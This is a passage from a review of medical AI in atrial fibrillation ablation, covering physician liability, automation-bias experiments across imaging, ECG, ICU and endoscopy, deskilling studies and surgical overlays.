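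An operator's liability depends largely on the kind of mistake. If the operator acted on a red signal that was only noise, a competent colleague could testify that the trace was obviously unreadable. If the label was correct but the tissue was irrelevant to the patient's AF, no colleague could have known that either. The patient would then find it hard to show that ablating the patch was negligent, unless they argued that the operator should not have adopted the strategy at all.

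That argument is possible because the American guideline rates the value of targets beyond PVI as uncertain. This uncertainty makes the conversation with the patient before the procedure more important. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that surgeons explain what the AI does, its particular risks, how they will check and override it, how much training they have had with it, and what the alternatives are. For a first ablation, one alternative is PVI alone.

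The developer and the hospital may share liability with the physician. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, a developer can be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or a failure to warn about known limits. A hospital can be negligent if it uses an unreliable system, neglects updates or keeps a system that performs poorly. Contracts may reduce the supplier's share of the liability, since suppliers can include disclaimers and clauses that make the hospital cover their losses.

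Because there are so few cases, researchers have studied mock jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a physician received treatment advice from an AI system and the patient was then harmed. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician who accepted the advice more favourably than the one who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice gave the physician no comparable protection. Hashimoto and colleagues also report that physicians who refuse an AI's advice to depart from standard care are no better protected if the patient does badly.

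In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) described to participants a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% of participants sided with the patient when an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% when the radiologist had used no AI and 50% when the AI had also missed it. Telling participants that half of the AI's alarms were false reduced the 73% to 49%. In a similar case of missed lung cancer, more participants again sided with the patient when the AI had disagreed with the radiologist, but information about false alarms helped the radiologist much less.

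Both experiments suggest that overruling an AI can increase a physician's legal risk if the patient is later harmed. Participants read short written stories and gave individual opinions, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating as a jury, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts of verdicts.

Ablation operators probably fear being sued for an override less than radiologists do. An expert can point to a missed bleed on a scan, but when AF returns after an operator has declined a proposal, nobody can show that the declined patch was responsible, and AF often returns even when operators accept every proposal. A saved map with an unablated red tag could still look bad in court. The operator also lacks the defence that worked best in the brain bleed case, because nobody knows the software's false alarm rate.

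The legal risk of accepting a proposal depends on where the target is. An injury to the oesophagus can be traced to lesions on the back wall of the atrium, and the operator cannot blame software that had no information about the oesophagus. A tachycardia that appears months after dozens of lesions is hard to attribute to any one of them. This probably makes operators careful near vulnerable structures but gives them little legal reason to refuse a doubtful proposal elsewhere. An unnecessary lesion on the front wall would seldom lead to a claim, and the operator could say that the software had marked the site.

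In Europe, juries rarely decide malpractice claims, and each country has its own law on physicians' negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive may move some claims towards manufacturers. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured patients will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they will have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts may presume either or both in some technically complex cases. A patient with a needless lesion would usually find it very hard to show a defect.

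## Experiments in which clinicians received wrong advice

Malpractice law and Article 14 of the AI Act both assume that a competent clinician can recognise bad advice. Researchers test this assumption by giving clinicians cases with known answers, along with advice that is wrong in some cases, and comparing the results with what clinicians achieve unaided or with sound advice. None of the participants in the studies below was performing an ablation, and most were assessing a trace, an image or a written case rather than caring for a patient.

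Researchers could run an experiment of this kind for ablation using wrong labels of dispersion, because experts can agree on which recordings meet the definition, but not using wrong targets, because nobody knows which targets are right.

The size of the effect depends partly on what researchers count. The simplest measure is the share of wrong advice that clinicians accept, but it includes clinicians who would have made the same mistake alone. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the misleading rate, which is the share of initially correct diagnoses that physicians change to wrong ones after seeing the AI's answer. These changes are the false conflict errors described earlier. The study compares the misleading rate with the correction rate, the share of initially wrong diagnoses that physicians correct with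 the AI's help.

### Electrocardiograms

Nearly all modern electrocardiogram (ECG) machines print a suggested diagnosis with the trace, and the physician must decide whether to believe it. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues tested this with 30 fellows (physicians training in a specialty) at a university hospital in Brno, 15 in cardiology and 15 in other branches of internal medicine. Each fellow diagnosed the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. In one round, the ECGs had no suggestion. In another, each had a single suggestion, and the investigators had deliberately made half of these wrong. In the final round, each ECG had four suggestions, only one of which was right.

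When the fellows saw a single suggestion, they accepted it nearly nine times in ten if it was correct. If it was wrong, cardiology fellows accepted it 30.7% of the time and the other fellows 42.3%, though this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.13). Cardiology fellows did better than the others without advice, but a correct suggestion brought both groups to the same level. The less expert fellows therefore gained more from good advice, and their results also changed more when the advice was bad.

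Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, appear to have analysed the same 9,000 readings, so the two papers probably describe one experiment. They report that a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by 43% among cardiology fellows and 59% among the others. These losses are larger than the acceptance rates, perhaps because a reader can reject a wrong suggestion and still make a wrong diagnosis.

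The fellows also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. When cardiology fellows made the right diagnosis, their confidence averaged 8.40 if the suggestion had been correct and 7.76 if it had been wrong, so even a suggestion they rejected seems to have lowered their confidence slightly. Confidence was generally a poor guide to accuracy, and Bond and colleagues found that wrong suggestions made it even less reliable. This weakens the case for having ablation operators look again only at the proposals they feel unsure about.

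Overall, the fellows were most accurate in the round with four suggestions. Novotny and colleagues think that having a choice made the fellows compare diagnoses instead of settling on the first one offered. But the list always included the right answer, which can't be guaranteed with a real program, and every fellow had seen the ECGs twice by then.

The participants were junior and had no patient history to check the suggestion against. They also had no time limit, which probably helped them. Novotny and colleagues cite a smaller, earlier experiment in which 30 residents read 23 ECGs. Wrong computer diagnoses influenced those readers too.

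An older study is closer to ablation because it asked physicians about treatment as well as diagnosis. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents at teaching conferences read a short case and a single ECG. Some also received a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, while the others received no computer reading. The false report made no detectable difference to how the residents interpreted the ECG (P = 0.62). Yet 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of those who didn't. Even among residents who themselves read the ECG as showing ischaemia, 54% of those who saw the false report recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who didn't.

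The study used only one ECG, so it can't show how general this is. But it suggests that the red signal might make an operator more willing to ablate at a site without changing how they describe the electrograms there. Testing only whether operators see dispersion in the traces would miss this, so a test should also record what they would do next.

Similar errors get through in routine care. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in one Swedish region whose ECG software had reported AF or atrial flutter, a more regular relative of AF. The software was wrong in 89 of them. Primary care physicians left 36 of these errors uncorrected, and 12 patients then received anticoagulants (drugs that reduce clotting) without good reason. The study used patient records, which can't show whether a physician studied the trace and agreed with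 the software or never looked at it. Not looking would also be automation bias, but better ECG-reading skills wouldn't prevent it.

### Mammograms and brain scans

Radiologists lost far more accuracy in an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the investigators had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

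When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 81.3% to 24.8% among those with moderate experience. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their proportion still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These results are several years old, and the simulated product had a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use, according to Sánchez. The radiologists also knew that no woman's care depended on their answers. The experiment is good evidence that experts can follow bad advice, but not of how often they do so at work. A newer mammography experiment, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, used more realistic mistakes. The investigators took ratings from an actual AI system and shifted 30% of them by one category.

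Sánchez also describes an experiment on omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts, while the investigators tracked their eyes. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the investigators deliberately included many AI errors. If the finding holds more widely, an operator who sees no colour on a patch may be less likely to notice dispersion there than one working without the software.

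The study that most resembles the use of ablation software used an AI that put marks, some of them false, on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each read 20 scans with and without the AI's marks, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. Where the marks were false, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count for moderately experienced readers was 18 without the AI and 14 with it, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times.

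The groups were so small that one unusually careful reader could have changed the result. Still, the false marks the investigators show may explain it. One was on a small funnel-shaped widening where a branch leaves an artery, and another was on an artery that divides and rejoins. Both are variations in anatomy that an experienced reader has probably seen before and can tell from an aneurysm.

### Written cases and the dispute over false information

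Advice can also be wrong in a consistent direction, for instance if a model has learned a false association and applies it to every patient of a certain type. Jabbour and colleagues tested such systematically biased advice in a randomised experiment with written cases, published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy to 61.7%. When the model also showed an explanation of its prediction, accuracy was 63.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that these were visual explanations, so the experiment doesn't rule out that other kinds would work better.

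Jabbour's team concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI. An editorial published with the study added that time pressure would probably worsen the problem. The experiment had no such pressure, but it also gave clinicians no chance to catch the error by repeating an examination or ordering another test, as they could with a real patient. An operator can record the signal again, which helps if the signal is noisy but probably not if the classifier consistently misreads one type of catheter.

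One way to prepare clinicians for wrong advice is to teach them about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the physicians, the investigators had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The other half received the suggestions unaltered.

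Three blinded physicians scored the participants' reasoning. The group that received the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the other group, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was also correct less often (76.1% of cases against 90.5%). The scores cover all six cases, so if the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points in those three. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the false suggestions may have been larger.

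The trial shows that these physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. But as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group, so it can't rule out that the training helped.

Another dispute is whether the trial measured automation bias at all. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the lower scores are the ordinary effect of false information. The objection is reasonable, because a physician can consult a usually reliable source, weigh what it provides and reach the wrong conclusion without having stopped checking. By the definition used here, automation bias occurs only when the advice replaces the physician's own checking, and the scores alone don't show whether it did.

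To separate the two explanations, the trial would have needed another group that received the same errors, word for word, attributed to a human colleague. If that group's scores had fallen just as far, the errors alone would explain the loss, whereas a smaller drop would mean that physicians were less critical of the advice because it came from a machine. Recording which parts of the case each physician reread before answering would also have helped, by showing whether they had checked the advice.

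Sánchez describes another experiment, which made the first of these comparisons. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent under both labels. This supports the view of Zwaan and colleagues, at least for that task.

The Pakistani trial compared flawed advice with good advice, so its 14-point difference may combine the harm done by errors with the loss of help in the affected cases. If physicians working alone would also have scored about 73%, the flawed advice was no worse than none. Testing this requires a control group without advice. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* had such a group. Eleven physicians read 16 written cases with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and 11 read the same cases without it. The list lacked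 the right diagnosis in eight cases. Those errors were the program's own, which is more realistic than planting them, but the program may have failed on the harder cases.

An ablation patient is left with the same scar whether the operator trusted a machine too much or just believed something false. The distinction matters more to the hospital. If operators tend to follow wrong advice whatever its source, warnings about machines in particular don't address the cause, and the hospital would do better to make errors rarer and easier to check for. Software would still differ from a colleague in practice, because it can make dozens of suggestions in one procedure and a colleague seldom does.

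*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which 59 nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 short cases. Every case came with a recommendation, which was wrong in 11 of the 21. Participants rejected 16.5% of the right recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones, even though they reported trusting the wrong ones less, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. The programme told them after every case whether the recommendation had been correct.

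This is weak evidence about specialists because participants came from a paid online panel and nobody independently checked their credentials. Choudhury and colleagues also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rate may be somewhat higher. The gap between trust and action is still useful, because it means that asking operators in a questionnaire whether they trust the software will not show whether they refuse its bad proposals.

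### Clinicians who kept to their own judgement

Some clinicians barely respond to AI advice, whether it is right or wrong. Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years' experience, to classify 24 sets of images of skin lesions as benign or malignant (*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2025). They gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice, which was sometimes wrong by design, and then gave a final answer.

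In 1,384 decisions, the dermatologists were wrong at first and the AI was right. They corrected their answer in 139 of these (10%). In another 569 decisions, they were right at first and the AI was wrong, and they kept their answer in 487 of these (85.6%). The advice therefore led to 139 corrections and 82 new mistakes, a net gain of 57 right answers in 5,352 decisions. This is the improvement of about 1% that Küper and colleagues report.

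Here the larger problem was under-reliance. The AI could have corrected about a quarter of all the dermatologists' decisions, but they let it correct fewer than 3%. The results also don't show that the dermatologists were good at recognising bad advice. They switched from a right answer to follow wrong advice 14% of the time, and from a wrong answer to follow right advice 10% of the time, so they resisted both kinds about equally. On the study's overall measure, they relied on correct advice only slightly more than on incorrect advice (Cohen's *d* = 0.1, where 0.2 counts as small).

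The participants were volunteers who responded to a mass email, so they may differ from other dermatologists. They judged images and could not examine the skin or ask how a lesion had changed. They also had to answer before seeing the advice, and this workflow may have made them more reluctant to switch.

Cardiologists showed similar independence in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*. Five of them read ultrasound recordings of the heart with and without an AI's guidance, looking for severe narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and none consistently accepted the AI's recommendations. Their average score for telling severe cases from the rest rose from 0.865 to 0.883 with the guidance (on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but the gain could be due to chance (P = 0.064). The cardiologists who accepted more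 of the guidance generally improved more, so some of the resistance probably made their readings less accurate. Five readers are too few to show how cardiologists in general behave.

Physicians can also be quite willing to change their minds. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. After answering each question about the case, the physicians received help from GPT-4 and could revise their answer. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. The study did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it did not test whether these physicians would have resisted it. It does show why a high rate of acceptance is not a fault in itself, since only 12% of the physicians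 had answered the first question correctly on their own, and people in that position should usually accept help.

### Why the results differ so much

The acceptance rates differ partly because they were measured differently. The ECG fellows' rates of 31% and 42% include those who would have missed the diagnosis without the wrong advice, while the dermatologists' 14% counts only those whose initial diagnosis was correct. The two groups' behaviour may therefore have differed less than these rates do.

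Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice among the mammogram readers, and no effect was visible among the most experienced readers of brain scans. More experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, although this would also have led them to reject some good advice. But experience protects clinicians only if it has taught them to recognise the error. Radiologists often learn from later tests whether a suspicious mark was cancer, whereas an operator with 20 years of pulmonary vein isolation may have seen few examples of dispersion and has never found out which dispersed patches mattered.

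A related factor is how hard the advice is to check. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps more in mammography and colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis because a clinician can easily inspect a flagged region, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. The 2009 ECG experiment fits this hypothesis in one respect, because the false report affected the residents' choice of treatment, which they couldn't read off the trace, but not their interpretation of the ECG. If the hypothesis is right, operators should be most vulnerable to bad advice when the decision depends on whether the tissue sustains AF, which they can't check at all.

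The share of wrong advice was unrealistically high in most of the experiments, from 30% among the mammograms to about half in the ECG study, the Pakistani trial and the online pilot. Such frequent errors may have made participants suspicious, so clinicians using a better system might miss a larger share of its mistakes. The Swedish records are consistent with this but don't prove it. The software was wrong in only 9% of patients, and physicians left 40% of its errors uncorrected. But rarer errors do less harm in total, even if clinicians catch a smaller share of them. In Sweden, uncorrected errors affected 36 of 988 patients, or 3.6%.

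The same calculation for ablation requires invented numbers, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the software places 50 tags in a procedure, five of them on tissue that doesn't show dispersion, and the operator accepts two of those five. The patient then receives two lesions that even the software's own definition doesn't justify. A hospital could reduce that number by improving the tags or the checking, so a low error rate doesn't prove that the checking works.

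Trust built up beforehand may explain some of the remaining differences. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built it with ten correct suggestions in a row. ECG software, by contrast, has a poor reputation. Most of the clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* didn't trust it, and one called it "wildly inaccurate". Some recalled teachers or colleagues telling them to ignore it. That may be why the ECG fellows seem to have followed wrong suggestions less often than the mammogram readers, though the fellows still accepted about a third of them.

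Ablation software starts with a better reputation, based on a randomised trial and a test in which it outperformed electrophysiologists. Operators seldom discover afterwards the mistakes that might lower their trust in it, because ablation removes the dispersion whether or not the proposal was right.

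## Evidence from live procedures and simulated wards

Unlike the readers in those experiments, operators gather the signal that the software analyses, so they can move the catheter and record again. They also know the patient, and they have far more to attend to than a case on a screen. Researchers have studied clinicians using AI in settings that share some of these conditions, including a simulated intensive-care ward, live ultrasound scans, colonoscopy and gallbladder surgery. Radiotherapy is also relevant because software there proposes regions for treatment.

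### Dosing advice at a simulated bedside

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, often lowers blood pressure. Intensive-care physicians treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. As with the choice of targets in AF, nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how 38 physicians responded to AI advice on these doses.

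Each physician entered a simulated ward six times. A mannequin lay in the bed, a monitor showed its vital signs, and a member of the research team played the nurse. The physician assessed the patient and chose doses for the next hour before seeing the AI's recommendation. They could then revise the doses, and they said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically.

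The investigators wrote the recommendations themselves, without a real AI, and made two of the six shown to each physician unsafe by setting one or both doses far too high or too low. One example was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already raised.

The physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The abstract's figure for the unsafe ones is 92% because it includes cases where physicians asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that a senior colleague would probably have rejected the advice. The 29% excludes such requests, which physicians also made after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the fair comparison is 83% with 29%. About two in five of the recommendations they stopped were safe, but stopping these wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a physician can reasonably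 prefer a different dose when nobody knows the right one.

This result is much better than those of most experiments with images and written cases, but the conditions were favourable. The physicians had already formed their own opinion, knew that nobody had tested the AI on patients in real time, and had no time limit (the investigators allowed about seven minutes per patient). Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of "unsafe" may have led them to overestimate how often physicians would stop bad advice. Being asked about a machine acting by itself may also have made the physicians more cautious. A tag on a map of the heart, however, does nothing until the operator delivers energy, so accepting it may feel like an ordinary clinical decision.

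The study provides little evidence about subtler errors. In ablation, the nearest equivalent of an extreme dose is a tag right in front of the oesophagus, or one from an electrode floating in blood. A slightly wrong dose is more like a tag on tissue that has clean, dispersed signals but plays no part in the AF, because nothing about it looks wrong. The investigators couldn't have scored physicians on slightly wrong doses because they didn't know the right ones.

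Some evidence suggests that advice affects even people who resist it. Festor and colleagues calculated how far each physician moved towards the AI's dose, as a fraction of the gap between the physician's planned dose and the AI's. A physician who planned 100 millilitres an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150 would score 0.25. This fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but unsafe recommendations were further from normal practice, so a similar fraction can mean a larger change. Vasopressor doses did shift more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute against 0.01. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice, by 40 millilitres an hour against 80. An operator might likewise refuse most of a marked region but still ablate more of it than they would have without the mark.

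Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked, but worked for only 19 of them. After unsafe advice, these physicians looked at the AI's screen about 37% more than after safe advice, but they did not look more at the AI's explanations, the chart, the monitor or the patient. They may not have needed to, since they had just examined the patient. An ablation operator who behaved the same way would study a doubtful red signal without measuring the traces behind it.

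Requests for a senior opinion rose from 40% before the physicians saw the AI's recommendation to 57% after an unsafe one, and junior physicians asked far more often than senior ones. In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to persuade the physician to accept the advice. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, accepted advice they had planned to stop. An operator who is the only electrophysiologist in the room can hear an opinion from the engineer or the nurse but may have no senior colleague to ask.

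### Ultrasound, where the person scanning shapes the answer

In the intensive-care simulation, the advice was the same whatever the physician did, but during an ultrasound scan, the person holding the probe controls which images the software receives. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to scan the same five patients, each with a lump in the thyroid, a gland in the neck. The participants were eight final-year medical students and 12 trainees in ear, nose and throat surgery, three junior and nine senior.

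Each participant scanned the lump, rated it on a standard risk scale, froze the image that showed it best and ran S-Detect, a Samsung program, on that image. S-Detect labelled the lump possibly benign or possibly malignant, and the participant then rated it again. The investigators used each rating and the lump's size to determine whether the lump called for a biopsy.

S-Detect was right 71% of the time on average, but its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who was scanning. Since every participant scanned the same patients on the same machines, the difference came from the images they chose. S-Detect recognised the one cancer in only 15% of scans and correctly classified one of the benign lumps in 55%.

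This range could have arisen by chance even if nobody was consistently better at choosing images, because each person scanned only five patients and a single different answer changes the score by 20 points. S-Detect was about equally accurate for senior trainees and students (72% and 74%), although experts rated the trainees' probe technique at 4.3 out of 5 and the students' at 2.6. There is firmer evidence that S-Detect can give different answers for different images of the same lump. Edström and colleagues also cite two studies of the breast version, in which the answer changed between two views of the same lump in 12% and 18% of cases.

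After seeing S-Detect's answer, participants changed their biopsy recommendation in 11 of 90 cases. Students and junior trainees made ten of those changes. Seven changes were from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, and overall accuracy was 69.8% before and 69.3% after. Eleven changes are too few to show that the software did harm.

Part of the trouble may have been that S-Detect assessed whether a lump was benign, while the participants had to decide whether to recommend a biopsy. The guideline bases that decision on a lump's appearance and size, and the experts judged that three of the four benign lumps needed a biopsy. S-Detect could therefore correctly label a lump benign and still lead someone to drop a biopsy that the guideline recommended. The lump with the most changed recommendations was one of these three, and S-Detect called it benign in 90% of scans. That doesn't prove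 the explanation, but ablation operators face the same problem, since a correct label from the software doesn't guarantee a sound decision.

Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, point out that the choice of view, probe pressure, focus and selected region can all change what thyroid software receives. Catheter placement has a closely similar effect in AF mapping, where the operator chooses the patch of atrial wall and controls how well the electrodes touch it. The angle also matters, because a pair of electrodes records a strong signal from a wave travelling along the line between them and a weak one from a wave that crosses it. Two operators could map the same atrium and obtain different tags, even if each supervised their own map conscientiously.

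Ablation operators can repeat a recording, because a catheter can stay in place for several samples or return to the same spot later, whereas S-Detect judged a single frozen image. The FIRMAP AF team mapped each position twice. Repeating the recording protects against a chance misplacement, but not against an operator who holds the catheter badly in the same way each time. That operator will also have trouble noticing the error, because someone who believes the contact is good will record the bad signal and then trust the resulting colour.

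### Colonoscopy and the cost of finding more

Colonoscopy follows the sequence of an ablation more closely than the other settings do. The endoscopist moves an instrument through the bowel while software marks suspicious areas on the live picture, often with a box, and the endoscopist decides whether to remove the tissue. The targets are polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall, and especially adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. Researchers usually measure performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

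*Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants, in which AI assistance during colonoscopy raised the adenoma detection rate by a fifth in relative terms and cut the share of adenomas missed by 55%. The gains look smaller in ordinary practice. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* analysed 17,604 colonoscopies and found a detection rate of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without. The extra adenomas were mostly tiny, and detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not improve. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial with very experienced endoscopists, found no benefit.

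*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, reports that the software also increases the removal of polyps that are not precancerous by about 11–39%. This figure doesn't measure automation bias, because an endoscopist may have looked carefully at a marked polyp and found it suspicious too. But it does show that software can lead a careful clinician to do more unnecessary procedures, even when it helps find more precancerous polyps. The review notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that using the software reduces cancers or deaths.

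Operators in TAILORED-AF also treated more tissue in the software group, and the benefit again depended on what the investigators counted. Endoscopists can learn which of the software's marks to distrust because a laboratory can examine a removed polyp and report whether it was an adenoma. Ablation removes no tissue for a laboratory to examine, so operators don't get this feedback.

### Skill when the software is off

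Clinicians who get used to the software pointing things out may become worse at finding them alone. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. According to Sánchez, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

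The same endoscopists were using AI on other patients during the later procedures, so the study did not test what happens when a hospital withdraws the software. It was also not randomised, and the fall may have other explanations. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, reports that the endoscopists performed about twice as many colonoscopies after AI was introduced, which may have made them less attentive during each one.

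*Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz, gives a detection rate of 28.4% before AI was introduced. Afterward, the rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. If the patients were similar throughout and the software helps, the rate with AI should have been higher than the original rate. Something besides lost skill, perhaps the workload or a change in the patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

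Marcin Romańczyk, one of the investigators, speculated that over-reliance explained part of the fall (Fortune, 2025). He also said the team couldn't tell whether the endoscopists saw less without AI or did the examination differently (Centrum.cz, *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*).

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did withdraw the software. It followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

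| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced endoscopists clearly found more polyps while they had the AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Six of the 13 endoscopists found fewer polyps at the end than at the beginning, five found more and two were unchanged, which is about what chance would produce.

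The study could still have missed a modest loss. Among the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Some of the less experienced ones did very few colonoscopies in the final phase, and one did only 14. They had also gained more than a year of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss. The endoscopists judged polyp size by eye.

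Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would reconcile the two studies, though the Polish one may have measured something else. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss long-term data from Japan, which showed no decline in unassisted detection over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls these data reassuring, but ordinary improvement with practice could have masked a loss in that study too.

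The Polish pattern is more relevant to ablation, because a hospital is likely to use the software in some procedures and not in others. Most operators probably have little skill at recognising dispersion to lose, given how electrophysiologists performed compared with VX1. The greater worry is that they will lose the skills that oversight depends on, such as noticing poor contact and measuring the cycle length. Operators practise these in every procedure, with or without the software, which ought to protect them, but the Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell even though they kept doing unassisted colonoscopies.

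Trainees may never acquire the skill at all. Vaishya and Vaish argue that an experienced surgeon can test the AI's advice against a framework built up over years, whereas a trainee may use the advice as that framework. The limited evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that beginners who trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, although the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists. In heart surgery, Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, regard the loss of manual skill through AI as plausible but not established.

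### Overlays in gallbladder surgery

When surgeons remove a gallbladder through small incisions, they watch the operation on a screen. The main danger is cutting the bile duct, which drains the liver. Major injuries happen in about 0.15–0.36% of operations, and an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries attributed 97% primarily to a visual illusion, in which the surgeon mistook one duct for another (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*). Software can label the ducts on the screen, or colour the areas where cutting is safe or hazardous, to help prevent this mistake.

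So far, there is little evidence that these systems prevent injuries. Cosma and colleagues examined 39 reports on them in detail, and none showed fewer bile duct injuries. In 24 of the reports, researchers had tested the system only on recorded images or on data from the same source as the training set. In eight, they had also tested it on later cases or at other hospitals. Six described its use in live operations to assess feasibility. Only one covered routine use, and its researchers measured how surgeons carried out the operation, not what happened to patients.

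This is partly because the injury is rare. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 31,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.3% to 0.15%. Ablation software is easier to test because AF returns often enough for a trial of 370 patients to find a difference.

The overlay has one advantage over a tag on a map of the atrium. A surgeon who doubts a label can clear away more tissue to see where the duct goes, or use a fluorescent dye that makes the bile ducts glow. But if the view misleads the surgeon, the overlay may be misleading too. Inflammation and scarring distort the anatomy, and the training data lack examples of them, since Cosma and colleagues found too few difficult operations in the data. A "safe" colour over the wrong duct would then confirm the surgeon's mistake.

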